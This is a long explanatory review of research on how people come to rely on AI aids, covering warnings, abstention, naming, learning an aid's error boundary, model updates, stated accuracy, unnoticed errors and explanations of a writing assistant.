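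An organisation may also weaken its own warning by advertising its chatbot as reliable, and it cannot count on a warning to protect it legally. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Blanchard and colleagues argue that organisations should make risky content easier to spot and check, because customers may not do so even after reading a warning.

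### Systems that sometimes give no advice

A system can also respond to doubt by withholding its answer, which researchers call abstention. In the first row of the invented example, a chatbot that withheld its 20 doubtful answers would leave the user with 92 correct answers, the same total as before. But someone who gets only 50% right alone would end up with 88, compared with 90 if they had seen and accepted the doubtful answers, which are right 60% of the time. Withholding an answer stops people from following a wrong one, but it also takes away answers that would have helped the least knowledgeable users.

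Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how an AI's withholding advice affects people's response to later advice. They analysed the choices of 455 people who each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. One group received advice every time. The other group saw "No advice available" on two of decisions three to six. On the last two decisions, both groups received advice that always recommended a good option other than the one they had first chosen.

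The 115 participants who rated their financial skills highest accepted this later advice 53.3% of the time if the system had abstained, compared with 38.2% if it had not. The others accepted it 68.1% of the time with abstention and 73.4% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of abstention differed between the two groups by a statistically significant amount. This difference depended on how skilled people thought they were, not on how accurate their first answers were.

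Abstention seems to have kept self-rated experts from becoming less willing to accept advice. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. Among those who experienced abstention, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. These figures come from only 182 decisions, but the two groups' similar early rates suggest that the instructions alone did not cause the later gap.

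Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to the effort of comparing each recommendation with one's own view. Self-rated experts reported less mental burden when the system sometimes abstained (2.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), while the other participants reported no difference. But reduced burden statistically accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance, so most of the effect is unexplained. The experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations did not differ significantly between the groups, so a higher opinion of its accuracy is an unlikely cause.

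The system never gave bad advice, and it abstained at random, although participants read that it would give recommendations when its input was likely to help. The experiment therefore shows that abstention can affect how receptive people are to advice, but not whether it helps them avoid errors. If a real system abstained on its weakest answers, its remaining advice would be more accurate, and people would have better reason to accept more of it.

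### Descriptions of a model's values

Companies can also describe the system itself. For *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts with automatic suggestions from GPT-4o. Some first saw bar charts of the AI's supposed values, based on its answers to 15 survey questions about topics such as family, work and religion.

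In the group without charts, AI suggestions made up 36.4% of the final text. Across the three groups that saw charts, the share was about a fifth lower on average. The difference was statistically significant only for people who saw the charts without first answering the survey questions themselves. AI suggestions made up 23.8% of their texts. Comparing people's values directly with the AI's did not produce a larger effect. The main test appears to treat each person's two texts as independent, which would exaggerate the strength of the evidence.

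The group with the significant fall wrote texts that were less alike and included more personal stories. This is a benefit if the aim is to preserve individual or cultural differences. But a favourite holiday has no correct description, so the experiment cannot show whether people rejected the right suggestions. Most suggestions were neutral on the values in the charts, so the charts could not have helped people much in choosing between them. Like a standing notice, the charts seem to have affected how much people used the system overall.

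### What the system is called

Langer and colleagues, in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), propose that the term used for a system, such as "AI", "algorithm" or "computer program", affects how people perceive and evaluate it. They point out that researchers have used these terms interchangeably. For example, one experiment had a computer "using an automated algorithm" decide on travel expenses, while another had a doctor consult a "computer program". If the terms create different expectations, seemingly conflicting results may partly reflect what participants thought the system was.

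A name can, however, change how people rate an adviser without changing what they do. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) describes a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, but the label affected neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. In the experiments by Rieger's group, whether an adviser was called an innovative AI or an established decision support system made little difference even to trust.

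Rahman and colleagues found the reverse pattern, where behaviour changed but ratings did not. They asked 240 people to rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and rank them again. When the AI framed its arguments around a participant's circumstances and values, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. The participants given personalised arguments did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. They noticed the personalisation and reported that the AI had influenced them more, but they moved towards its recommendation anyway.

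## Learning where an aid goes wrong

If a chatbot's expressions of doubt match its mistakes, its users can see which answers to check. With most aids, users have to learn this from experience. The driver with the navigation app, for example, might realise after a few slow trips that it picks bad routes on match days. Researchers use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases an aid gets right and those it gets wrong. Someone who knows an aid's error boundary can accept its output on one side and use their own judgement on the other.

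### A game about an AI's mistakes

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people learn an error boundary. Online workers played assembly-line inspectors who decided whether each object was defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. Players could accept it or press a "compute" button, which gave them the right answer but earned them nothing.

| Player's choice | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
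|---|---|---|
| Accept | Gain 4 cents | Lose 16 cents |
| Compute | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs imitate high-stakes work, where a mistake does more harm than a success does good. One wrong acceptance cancels out four right ones, so accepting makes money on average only when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right. If Marvin is right about 80 of 100 objects, a player who accepts every recommendation gains $3.20 and loses $3.20, breaking even, while a player who knows which 20 Marvin gets wrong can accept only the other 80 and keep the $3.20.

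Bansal and colleagues decided at random which objects counted as defective, so players could not learn to spot the defects themselves. They could do well only by using the result of each choice to learn when the aid, Marvin, was likely to be wrong. On average, their earnings came closer to the best possible as the game went on.

One player's record shows how this learning can happen. Marvin was wrong about every small circle, whatever its colour. After losing money on a small red circle, the player began overriding Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. After a few more losses, the player overrode Marvin on small blue circles too, then made another mistake on a small red one. From then on, the player treated all small circles alike and made the best choice every time. Most of the mistakes came before round 45.

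This player's first model was too narrow because it left out some of Marvin's errors. A model can also be too broad. Someone who distrusted Marvin on all small objects would have pressed "compute" on small squares that Marvin got right. At these payoffs, a player loses 16 cents for each error a narrow model misses, but forgoes only 4 cents each time a broad model leads them to press "compute" unnecessarily, so a player who is still learning should lean towards the broad model.

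*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* reports that, in another game, people who won more often alongside an AI had better estimates of what it could do. But winning may also have taught them more about the AI, so the link does not show whether the better estimates or the wins came first.

### What makes a boundary hard to learn

Players earned less when Marvin's errors fell into two separate groups (say, red squares and small circles) than when they formed one (say, red squares). This comparison is fair only if Marvin's accuracy is the same in both cases, because a second group of errors can also lower earnings by making Marvin wrong more often. Players earned more when a single group of errors was more specific, such as small red circles rather than all small circles. They did worse when the objects had more visible features, because more features allow more possible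 explanations for each error.

Bansal and colleagues also varied how consistently Marvin's errors followed the rule. In the table, "matching" objects fit the description of Marvin's errors. The last two columns, calculated from the payoffs, give the average result of accepting Marvin's advice.

| Marvin wrong on matching objects | Marvin wrong on other objects | Accepting on matching objects | Accepting on other objects |
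|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In every row, the best policy is to press "compute" on matching objects and accept Marvin's advice on the rest. In the first three versions, the share of players who made the best choice rose over time and reached 100%. In the last version, where Marvin also made errors outside the rule, the share stayed close to 50%.

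Bansal and colleagues conclude that people find it hard to learn a boundary with errors on both sides. The small reward for learning it may also help explain the players' behavior. Accepting Marvin's advice on the other objects earned an average of only 1 cent per object, with a 16-cent loss about one time in seven, so a cautious player could have understood the boundary and still pressed "compute" every time.

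The experiments were also small, with 25 players in each version. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not trying. That probably removed some who tried but failed to learn, especially in the harder versions, so the results overstate how well people learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research compared different patterns of AI errors, so there are few other results to check these against.

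Whether errors look random depends partly on what the user can see. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor using an AI that predicts which patients will return to hospital. If the AI's errors depend on a test result the doctor never looks at, two patients may seem identical to the doctor even though the AI is right about one and wrong about the other. The doctor may also know something missing from the AI's data, such as whether a patient takes their medicine.

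An organisation might therefore do better with a slightly less accurate aid if its errors are easier to predict. Under the game's payoffs, a player who accepts all the advice of a 92% accurate Marvin with unpredictable errors would earn $2.40 per 100 objects, while a player who has learned to avoid the errors of a 90% accurate Marvin would earn $3.60.

### When an update breaks what users have learned

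In a companion paper from 2019, the same researchers found that replacing an aid with a more accurate version can make the person and aid perform worse together. This can happen if the new version makes mistakes on cases that the old one got right, because users have learned to trust the aid on those cases.

The game's payoffs show how large the loss can be. Suppose 20 of every 100 objects are small circles, the old Marvin is wrong about all of them, and a player has learned this. An update then halves the errors to 10. In one version of the update, the remaining errors are all on small circles. In the other, Marvin gets every small circle right but is now wrong about 10 large squares.

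| Marvin | Accuracy | Earnings if the player still avoids only small circles | Earnings after learning the new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | $3.20 | – |
| Update with errors only on small circles | 90% | $3.20 | $3.60 |
| Update with errors on large squares | 90% | $1.20 | $3.60 |

With the last version, the player accepts 70 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones, and gains nothing from Marvin's improvement on small circles. The player earns less than before the update even though Marvin makes half as many mistakes.

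Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility with the old version as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new one also gets right. The first update scores 80 out of 80, or 100%, and the second scores 70 out of 80, or about 88%. They suggest training new versions with an extra penalty for new errors on cases where users had learned to trust the old one. This may reduce accuracy, so it makes most sense when users have a good model of the old version and a new kind of mistake would have serious consequences. Users who never learned where the old version went wrong have less to lose from the change.

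### First impressions

Players who learn quickly from their first few losses might also judge an aid too quickly. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers. For each of ten tables from company reports, participants saw a greenhouse-gas emissions figure that supposedly came from an AI and decided whether it was correct. The first three figures were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the rest. Everyone then saw the same seven figures, four of which were wrong.

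Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong made no meaningful difference to how participants handled the other seven. People who had seen three errors were about as accurate as those who had seen none, and were no quicker to reject a figure. Rushing through the first three tables does not explain this, since participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of them and 48 seconds on each later one.

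Beck and colleagues suggest that participants either judged every figure afresh or already had firm opinions about AI. A third possibility is that many did not notice the early mistakes, and so did not form a bad impression of the aid from them. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules.

Other experiments have found that the order of an aid's successes and failures does matter. Beck and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nourani and others in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a simulated X-ray task in which an aid's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same partway through. Participants adjusted their estimates of its reliability, and those with the highest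 expectations of automation reacted most to the change. First impressions may therefore have some influence, but people can revise them.

Participants' existing opinions of AI predicted more about their performance than the first three tables did. Among participants who had answered questions about AI a week earlier, those with a more favourable view missed more of the AI's errors and were less accurate. Four of the last seven figures were wrong, so anyone inclined to reject the AI's suggestions had an advantage. With an aid that was right nine times in ten, the same inclination could easily have made them less accurate.

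### Errors on tasks that people find easy

The kind of mistake an aid makes may affect people more than its timing. In 2006, Madhavan and colleagues asked people to detect targets with an automated aid. In their first experiment, the aid missed either easy targets or difficult ones. In the second, it made errors either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones. In both experiments, people trusted the aid less when it made errors on easy trials, and they disagreed with it more on difficult trials too.

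*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* offers the simple explanation that people are more likely to notice errors on easy tasks. If a target is hard to see, they may not realise that the aid has missed it. The mistakes that Müller-Trede and colleagues studied were also easy to recognise.

Losing trust after such errors is reasonable if the same cases are hard for the aid and for people. But an aid may have different strengths from people, and abandoning it can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a person and an aid each judge 50 easy images and 50 difficult ones.

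| | Right on easy images | Right on difficult images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 49 | 30 | 79 |
| Aid alone | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Person decides easy images, aid decides difficult ones | 49 | 45 | 94 |

The aid's 10 errors on easy images don't matter in the last row, because the person can judge those images without help. But someone who sees the errors and stops using the aid altogether drops from a possible 94 to 79. The reaction that Madhavan and colleagues found is harmful because it extends to difficult cases, where people most need the aid.

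### Agreement with one's own answer

Outside a game, people often have to judge an aid without learning whether it was right. A college that uses a model to select students will never find out how the rejected applicants would have done. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, proposed that people then judge the model by how often it agrees with them, especially when they feel sure of their own answer.

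Participants in their experiments predicted whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. They made a prediction, saw the model's and then gave a final answer. The first experiment had 30 predictions. For the first 20, an earlier study with 315 people had found that most people gave the same answer and felt confident in it. The model matched that answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these 20. The researchers used the last 10 predictions, which were the same for everyone, to measure reliance.

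Without feedback, participants relied more on the model that had agreed with them more. But some of the popular answers were wrong, so the model that always gave the popular answer repeated people's mistakes.

Agreement can be a useful cue, but how useful depends on the user's own accuracy. If there are two possible answers and the two parties' errors are independent, then:

Agreement rate = (user's accuracy × aid's accuracy) + (user's error rate × aid's error rate)

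Suppose a driver picks the faster of two routes 70% of the time and uses an app that is right 90% of the time. The driver will agree with the app on 66% of trips (63% where both are right and 3% where both are wrong). If the driver treats every disagreement as the app's mistake, the app will seem only 66% accurate. On trips where the driver is right 95% of the time, they will agree on 86%, which is much closer to the app's actual accuracy. It therefore makes sense for people to judge an aid by the cases they feel sure about, provided they are usually right about those cases.

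The calculation fails if the driver and the app make the same mistakes. An app that always chose the route the driver would have chosen would be right only 70% of the time. The driver might think it was perfect, although it could never improve a trip. Lu and Yin warn that people who are unaware of their own biases may rely too much on a model that shares them, and too little on one that could correct them.

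In their second experiment, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 predictions that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Participants then based their reliance mostly on that figure, and their earlier agreement with the model no longer had much effect. A third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Confident disagreement reduced their reliance if they had also been confident in most of the cases where they agreed, but made no difference if they had been unsure in most of those cases.

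### Being told how often an aid errs

People do not simply adopt an aid's stated accuracy, even though it seems to offer a way to judge the aid without feedback. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach studied how well laypeople understand the relationship between a model's accuracy on test data and its performance in use. They measured trust by people's own ratings and by how often people changed a prediction to match the model's. Lu and Yin cite the study as evidence that the accuracy people observe in use affects how much they rely on a model.

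In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants in a simulated warehouse that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. It was 75% reliable for everyone. Those who heard 60% or 75% later underestimated its reliability, even though 75% was correct. Those who heard 90% gave the most accurate estimates. The exaggeration seems to have offset people's tendency to underrate an imperfect aid. That is a poor reason for designers to exaggerate, because they cannot know in advance how much a given user will underrate the aid.

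A single accuracy figure also doesn't show what kind of errors an aid makes. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 people look for mines in sonar images of the seabed with the help of a detector. The detector had two settings. On 100 images, half of which contained a mine, both settings were right 83 times, but one gave fewer false alarms and missed more mines.

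| Setting | False alarms | Missed mines | Chance of a mine after an alarm | Chance of a mine without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 6 | 11 | 39 of 45 (87%) | 11 of 55 (20%) |
| More false alarms | 12 | 5 | 45 of 57 (79%) | 5 of 43 (12%) |

A user who knows the setting can rely a little less on alarms when false ones are common, and trust an image without an alarm more. Knocton and colleagues told half the participants the false-alarm rate and left the others to work it out without feedback.

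Participants informed of the detector's false-alarm rate trusted it more than uninformed participants did. They were about equally ready to report a mine at either setting, which is sensible because mines were equally common in both. The uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the detector raised more false alarms. However, the information did not make anyone better at telling mines from other objects. Participants were right on 81% or 82% of images with the detector, depending on the setting, and on 84% without it after some practice.

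### Errors that users do not notice

People who estimate an aid's error rate from experience can count only the errors they notice. If someone accepts 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, but notices only five of the errors and counts everything else as right, they will estimate the error rate at 5% instead of 20%.

Apparent reliability = 1 − (true error rate × share of errors noticed)

The apparent reliability is 1 − (0.20 × 0.25), or 95%, although the aid is only 80% reliable. A user who would be right 85% of the time alone follows the aid because it seems more accurate, and gets five more cases in every 100 wrong as a result.

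The mistake comes from how the user counts as well as how little the user checks. Someone who checks 25 outputs chosen at random will also find five errors on average, and dividing five by 25 gives the true error rate of 20%. But choosing which outputs to check can instead make the estimate too high. Someone who checks only the 10 most suspicious outputs and finds five errors may conclude that the aid is wrong half the time.

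Uneven checking can also distort a person's idea of the error boundary. Suppose an accountant asks a chatbot about tax and medicine, and it is wrong equally often on both. The accountant notices most of the tax errors but few of the medical ones, and concludes that the chatbot is better at medicine. This conclusion reflects the limits of the accountant's own knowledge, and it leads the accountant to trust the chatbot most where its errors are hardest to catch. Training that exposes people to an aid's failures avoids this problem because the trainer can make sure they see each one.

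The effort of correcting an error also affects whether people report it. In the experiment on emissions figures, half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) uses a computer simulation to explore how selective checking might spread through a group. In the simulation, 400 agents repeatedly solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check it. An agent learns whether an answer is correct only by checking it. If it accepts the answer unchecked, it receives a weaker signal that tends to make the AI look better than it is.

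In some versions, an agent was more likely to accept answers unchecked after its neighbours did so. With hard tasks and a poor AI, this raised over-reliance from about 0.30 to 0.51, on a measure that counts each wrong answer accepted unchecked as 1 and each partly right one as 0.5. Letting agents see when their neighbours checked an answer reversed the increase. When agents learned only from their neighbours' outcomes, their opinions of the AI became more alike, but over-reliance did not increase.

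Biswas assumed that the simulated agents learn the truth only by checking and that unchecked use makes them too optimistic. The results follow from those assumptions, so they are not evidence about people. The results do suggest an experiment in which some people see their colleagues accept answers unchecked and others see their colleagues check them.

### Guessing what a language model can do

General-purpose language models make this kind of learning harder. Players of the assembly-line game saw objects with a few features and learned the result of each choice. Chatbot users ask about almost anything and often never find out whether an answer was right. The developer may also replace the model before users have learned much about it. Users therefore have to guess from a few answers how well the model will handle a very different question.

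A method from educational testing, item response theory, shows how such a guess can work. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty:

Chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A wrong answer to an easy question should lower a user's estimate of a chatbot's ability much more than a wrong answer to a hard one. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be strong, with an ability of 2, or weak, with an ability of 0. On a hard question, with a difficulty of 2, a strong chatbot has a 50% chance of failing and a weak one has an 88% chance. If the chatbot fails, the user should put the chance that it is weak at about 64%. On an easy question, with a difficulty of −2, the chances of failure are about 2% and 12%, so after a failure the user should put the chance that the chatbot is weak at about 87%.

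This reasoning is sound only if the user correctly judges how difficult each question is for the chatbot. A user who doesn't know this will probably assume that questions that are easy for people are also easy for the chatbot. If different questions are difficult for the chatbot, the user will infer too much from some failures and too little from others. Kelly and colleagues have used item response theory to study people's mental models of AI in this way.

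Researchers describe the abilities of language models as a "jagged frontier", because a model can fail at something most people find easy and succeed at something very few can do. Earlier models could write in dozens of languages but miscount the letters in a common word. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reviews some evidence that people find this unevenness hard to allow for. Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that people who have seen an AI attempt one task often cannot predict from this how it will do on another. Papenmeier and colleagues found that people think an AI is less accurate if its errors are on easy tasks rather than hard ones, as did Raux and Dreyfuss.

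Anthis and colleagues then tested whether errors on easy tasks also make people use an AI less. They recruited 577 adults in the United States to work with a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to larger ones with branches. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, which were the simplest diagrams for half the participants and the most complex for the other half.

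Participants next bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams. They would earn 50 cents for each diagram it drew correctly. For each bid, the computer picked a random price, and participants paid that price and used the tool if their bid was at least as high. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid |
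|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents |

Participants bid less when they had seen the tool fail more often, as the researchers expected, but they did not abandon it. If they had expected it to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and cared only about their average earnings, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The actual bids were lower, and they fell by only 6 cents from the fewest failures to the most, instead of 20. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, so doubts about their own skill may have kept bids low even when the tool had done well.

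Average bids were 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, which is not a significant difference. The experiment was large enough to make a difference of 5 cents unlikely, though a small one is possible. The result therefore does not support the idea that people rely less on a language model after it fails at something easy.

It gives some evidence that such failures change what people believe. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, participants who had seen failures on simple diagrams became more negative than those who had seen failures on complex ones, though the difference was only just significant. In a later, unplanned analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones. This would make sense if people who know more about AI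 no longer expect the things they find easy to be easy for AI.

The results may differ from Madhavan's partly because all the failures were equally visible. Participants saw the intended diagram and the tool's version, then read a summary of the tool's successes and failures, so a failure on a simple diagram was no easier to notice than one on a complex diagram. If errors on easy tasks damage trust mainly because people notice them more, this design would have removed most of the effect.

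Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with unusual weaknesses as long as those weaknesses are clear. They point out that calculators are far better than people at arithmetic and cannot hold a conversation, yet people rely on them without hesitation. The demonstration showed the diagrams in order of difficulty, which made the pattern in the tool's failures easy to spot. The researchers expect that failures with no visible pattern, such as those caused by unusual characters in the labels, would reduce reliance more than failures on simple diagrams did, but they have not yet tested this.

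Researchers also cannot tell from an average bid whether participants learned where the tool goes wrong. Someone who had seen it fail on simple diagrams could sensibly bid little for those and a lot for complex ones, while someone who had seen it fail on complex ones could do the reverse, and both might bid 24 cents on average. Researchers would need to compare each group's bids for simple diagrams with its bids for complex ones.

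## Explaining how a writing assistant works

People who learn an aid's error boundary by using it make mistakes along the way. Explaining the aid to them beforehand could give them a good mental model with fewer mistakes. An explanation can cover how to operate an aid, how it works inside or where it goes wrong, and these may affect reliance differently.

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of mental model. Someone with a functional model knows how to use a system but not how it works in detail, while someone with a structural model also understands how and why it works. For example, a driver with a functional model of a navigation app knows how to enter a destination and ask for another route. A driver with a structural model might also know that the app estimates traffic from the speed of other drivers' phones, and could work out that it has little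 traffic data for a road nobody has used that morning.

Safety research gives some reason to prefer structural models. In one study, drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding its unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only the controls. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites this study and tests whether the same is true of an AI that suggests sentences.

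### Forty-eight cover letters

Participants had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer-service job at a fictional company. When they pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text, and they could accept one or ignore them all. They could also type guidance such as "use positive language" into an instruction box. GPT-3.5, an older language model, generated the suggestions, and the researchers had it rewrite two of every five to include one grammar or spelling error.

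The researchers chose people who knew little about AI writing assistants, so that a short video could shape their mental models. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video with the same material and an explanation of how the assistant worked. This second group learned that a language model generates a list of suggestions, that the system filters the list before showing it, and that the text already in the letter affects the suggestions.

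Rismani and colleagues expected the structural group to use the assistant more deliberately. They predicted that this group would request and accept more suggestions, edit them more and give more instructions, while writing about as much original text as the functional group. They also expected the structural group to write better letters with fewer errors, and to rate both the assistant and their own letters more highly.

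The table gives the main results. All the p-values are two-sided, which for three of them means doubling the published one-sided figure.

| Measure | Functional group | Structural group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a quiz about the assistant (out of 7) | 5.17 | 6.08 | .002 |
| Suggestions accepted per request | 65% | 69% | .51 |
| Share of the letter that participants wrote themselves | 61% | 58% | .61 |
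| Share of accepted suggestions with an error | 14.6% | 22.6% | .08 |
| Accepted suggestions with an error, per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 | .015 |
| Ease of use (1–5) | 3.88 | 4.38 | .04 |

The structural group understood the assistant better, but its letters contained more errors. Grammarly, a proofreading program, suggested 1.6 corrections per 100 words for the functional group's letters and significantly more for the structural group's, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations. With 24 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.25, so the true difference could be trivial or very large. Rismani and colleagues used a one-sided test, even though the difference went against their prediction. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about .025, which is still significant.

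The researchers found no significant difference in how much participants requested, edited or steered the suggestions. Two of the researchers rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone, and these ratings did not differ significantly either. The structural group rated the assistant 0.60 standard deviations easier to use, but this result did not meet the stricter threshold that the researchers set because they had tested five ratings.

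### Why the letters had more errors

Rismani and colleagues suggest, as one plausible reading, that the longer video made the assistant seem competent, so people trusted it too much. They did not ask participants how much they trusted the assistant, and the answers they did collect give this reading limited support. On a five-point scale, the structural group's agreement that the suggestions were free of errors averaged 2.13, compared with 1.71 in the functional group. The difference was not significant, and both groups plainly knew that the suggestions contained errors.

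Both groups also avoided most of these errors. Two in five suggestions were flawed, so someone choosing at random would have had errors in 40% of the suggestions they accepted, well above either group's rate. So although the structural group may have been less vigilant, it did not behave as if the assistant were perfect.

The longer video might have reduced vigilance by mentioning that the system filters its suggestions. Participants may have assumed that the filter removed bad suggestions, when it removed only duplicates and blocked content. The researchers did not test this, but they could do so with a version of the video that doesn't mention the filter.

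Other explanations don't involve mental models. The structural group watched a video more than twice as long as the functional group's. All of the functional group correctly rejected the quiz statement that the assistant "does not rely on AI", but only 79% of the structural group did. Rismani and colleagues think that some participants misread the statement, perhaps partly because of the longer video. If participants were tired enough to miss the "not", they might also have missed spelling mistakes in a letter.

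The functional group also had more native English speakers (16 of 24) than the structural group (10 of 24). When Rismani and colleagues took native language into account, the difference in flawed suggestions accepted per word was no longer significant (p = .073). They report no such adjustment for the errors Grammarly found in the finished letters. Adjusting matters more there because participants wrote about 60% of the text themselves, so some of the errors were presumably their own.

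### What 48 people can show

The pilot study, which had eight participants, found the opposite of the main experiment. In the pilot, 22% of the suggestions that the functional group accepted contained errors, compared with 11% for the structural group. In the main experiment, the error rates were about 15% for the functional group and 23% for the structural group.

The researchers chose their sample size by assuming that the true effect was as large as the one in their pilot (0.83 standard deviations). But if the pilot had four people in each group, its 95% confidence interval ran from about −0.6 to 2.3 standard deviations, so it could not establish even the direction of the effect.

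A sample of 48 is also too small to reliably detect any effect that isn't large. If the longer video changed some behaviour by 0.4 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference less than a third of the time. The similar acceptance rates therefore don't show that the videos had no effect on acceptance. The structural group's true rate could plausibly be 7 percentage points lower than the functional group's or 14 points higher. When a small experiment does find a significant difference, it tends to overestimate the effect.

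Nearly everyone agrees that the planted errors are errors, so the researchers could count them without judging anyone's taste. But spotting them requires good English and attention, and knowing how a language model works helps with neither. Accepting a flawed suggestion is also not always a mistake, since some participants said they accepted one and then corrected it. Real assistants can also produce inaccurate or biased text, which is harder to recognise. The experiment gives some evidence that a structural model does not make people better proofreaders, but it cannot show whether one would help them question a false claim.

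### Teaching people about a music recommender

Rismani and colleagues expected structural knowledge to help partly because of research on music recommenders by Kulesza's group. In the group's 2012 study, 62 people used an internet radio service called AuPair for five days. They could create stations, rate songs and tell the service to prefer or avoid certain kinds of music. Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. About half had another 15 minutes on how the service worked, including how it used the words people write about artists to decide which were similar.

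The extra teaching improved understanding, and people who had it scored higher on a test both straight after the tutorial and five days later. Five days of using the service did not significantly change either group's average score. Yet the people without the extra teaching became more confident that they understood the service. Their confidence rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, and by the end they were about as confident as the people who had the extra teaching.

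It is less clear whether people got better music. The two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with their playlists, and people with better final scores were not significantly more satisfied. Kulesza and colleagues did find that people whose understanding improved most over the five days were more likely to think their adjustments had been worth the effort. But improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in these answers, and people who were already enjoying the service may have paid more attention to how it worked.

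Of the 30 people with the extra teaching, 22 became more confident in their ability to use computers, compared with 16 of the 32 without it. The researchers report that 22 out of 30 is significantly more than half, but comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about .06, so the evidence that the extra teaching raised confidence is suggestive at best.

Structural teaching therefore had at most modest benefits in the music study, so the two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The tasks also differed. AuPair users had to work out how to get better songs, and knowing the mechanism could help. Someone who knew how the service compared artists might realise that an unusual word such as "Merseybeat" would steer it better than a common one such as "oldies", and could then judge the result by listening to the next song. Participants in the writing experiment mainly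 needed to notice errors, and knowing the mechanism did not help them do that.

The instruction box was the part of the writing task most like AuPair. The structural group tended to write fuller instructions in it, such as "highlight using positive language that I am motivated and detail-oriented", while the functional group wrote "use positive language". This difference involved only a few cases, and the researchers are cautious about it, but it appeared where knowing how the assistant worked was most likely to help.

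### Knowing the mechanism and knowing the failures

People can know how a system works without knowing where it fails. The soldier-detection experiments were early evidence of this, because explaining why the detector might err increased reliance even on a poor detector. Conversely, players of the assembly-line game learned which objects Marvin got wrong without knowing anything about how it worked.

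Knowing how a writing assistant works sometimes lets people predict its mistakes. Someone who knows that a simple spell-checker compares each word with a dictionary can deduce that it will miss "there" where the writer meant "their". This kind of deduction is less useful with a language model. A person who knows that the model produces likely continuations of a text can infer that it may write plausible falsehoods, but not which sentences are false.

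In the cover-letter experiment, the assistant's errors came from a separate step that altered two suggestions at random, so participants could not have predicted them even with a perfect understanding of how language models choose words. However, the researchers had told the model to put each error within the first eight words of the suggestion. A ten-second notice that two in five suggestions contain an error, usually near the start, might have helped participants more than five extra minutes of explanation about the mechanism.

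A larger experiment could test this by explaining the mechanism to one group, the pattern of failures to another, both to a third and neither to a fourth. All the videos should be the same length. If knowing the failures is what matters, the groups that hear about them should accept fewer flawed suggestions without accepting fewer sound ones.

### Explanations attached to single answers

A system can also give an explanation with each output, which might help users recognise wrong ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that such explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

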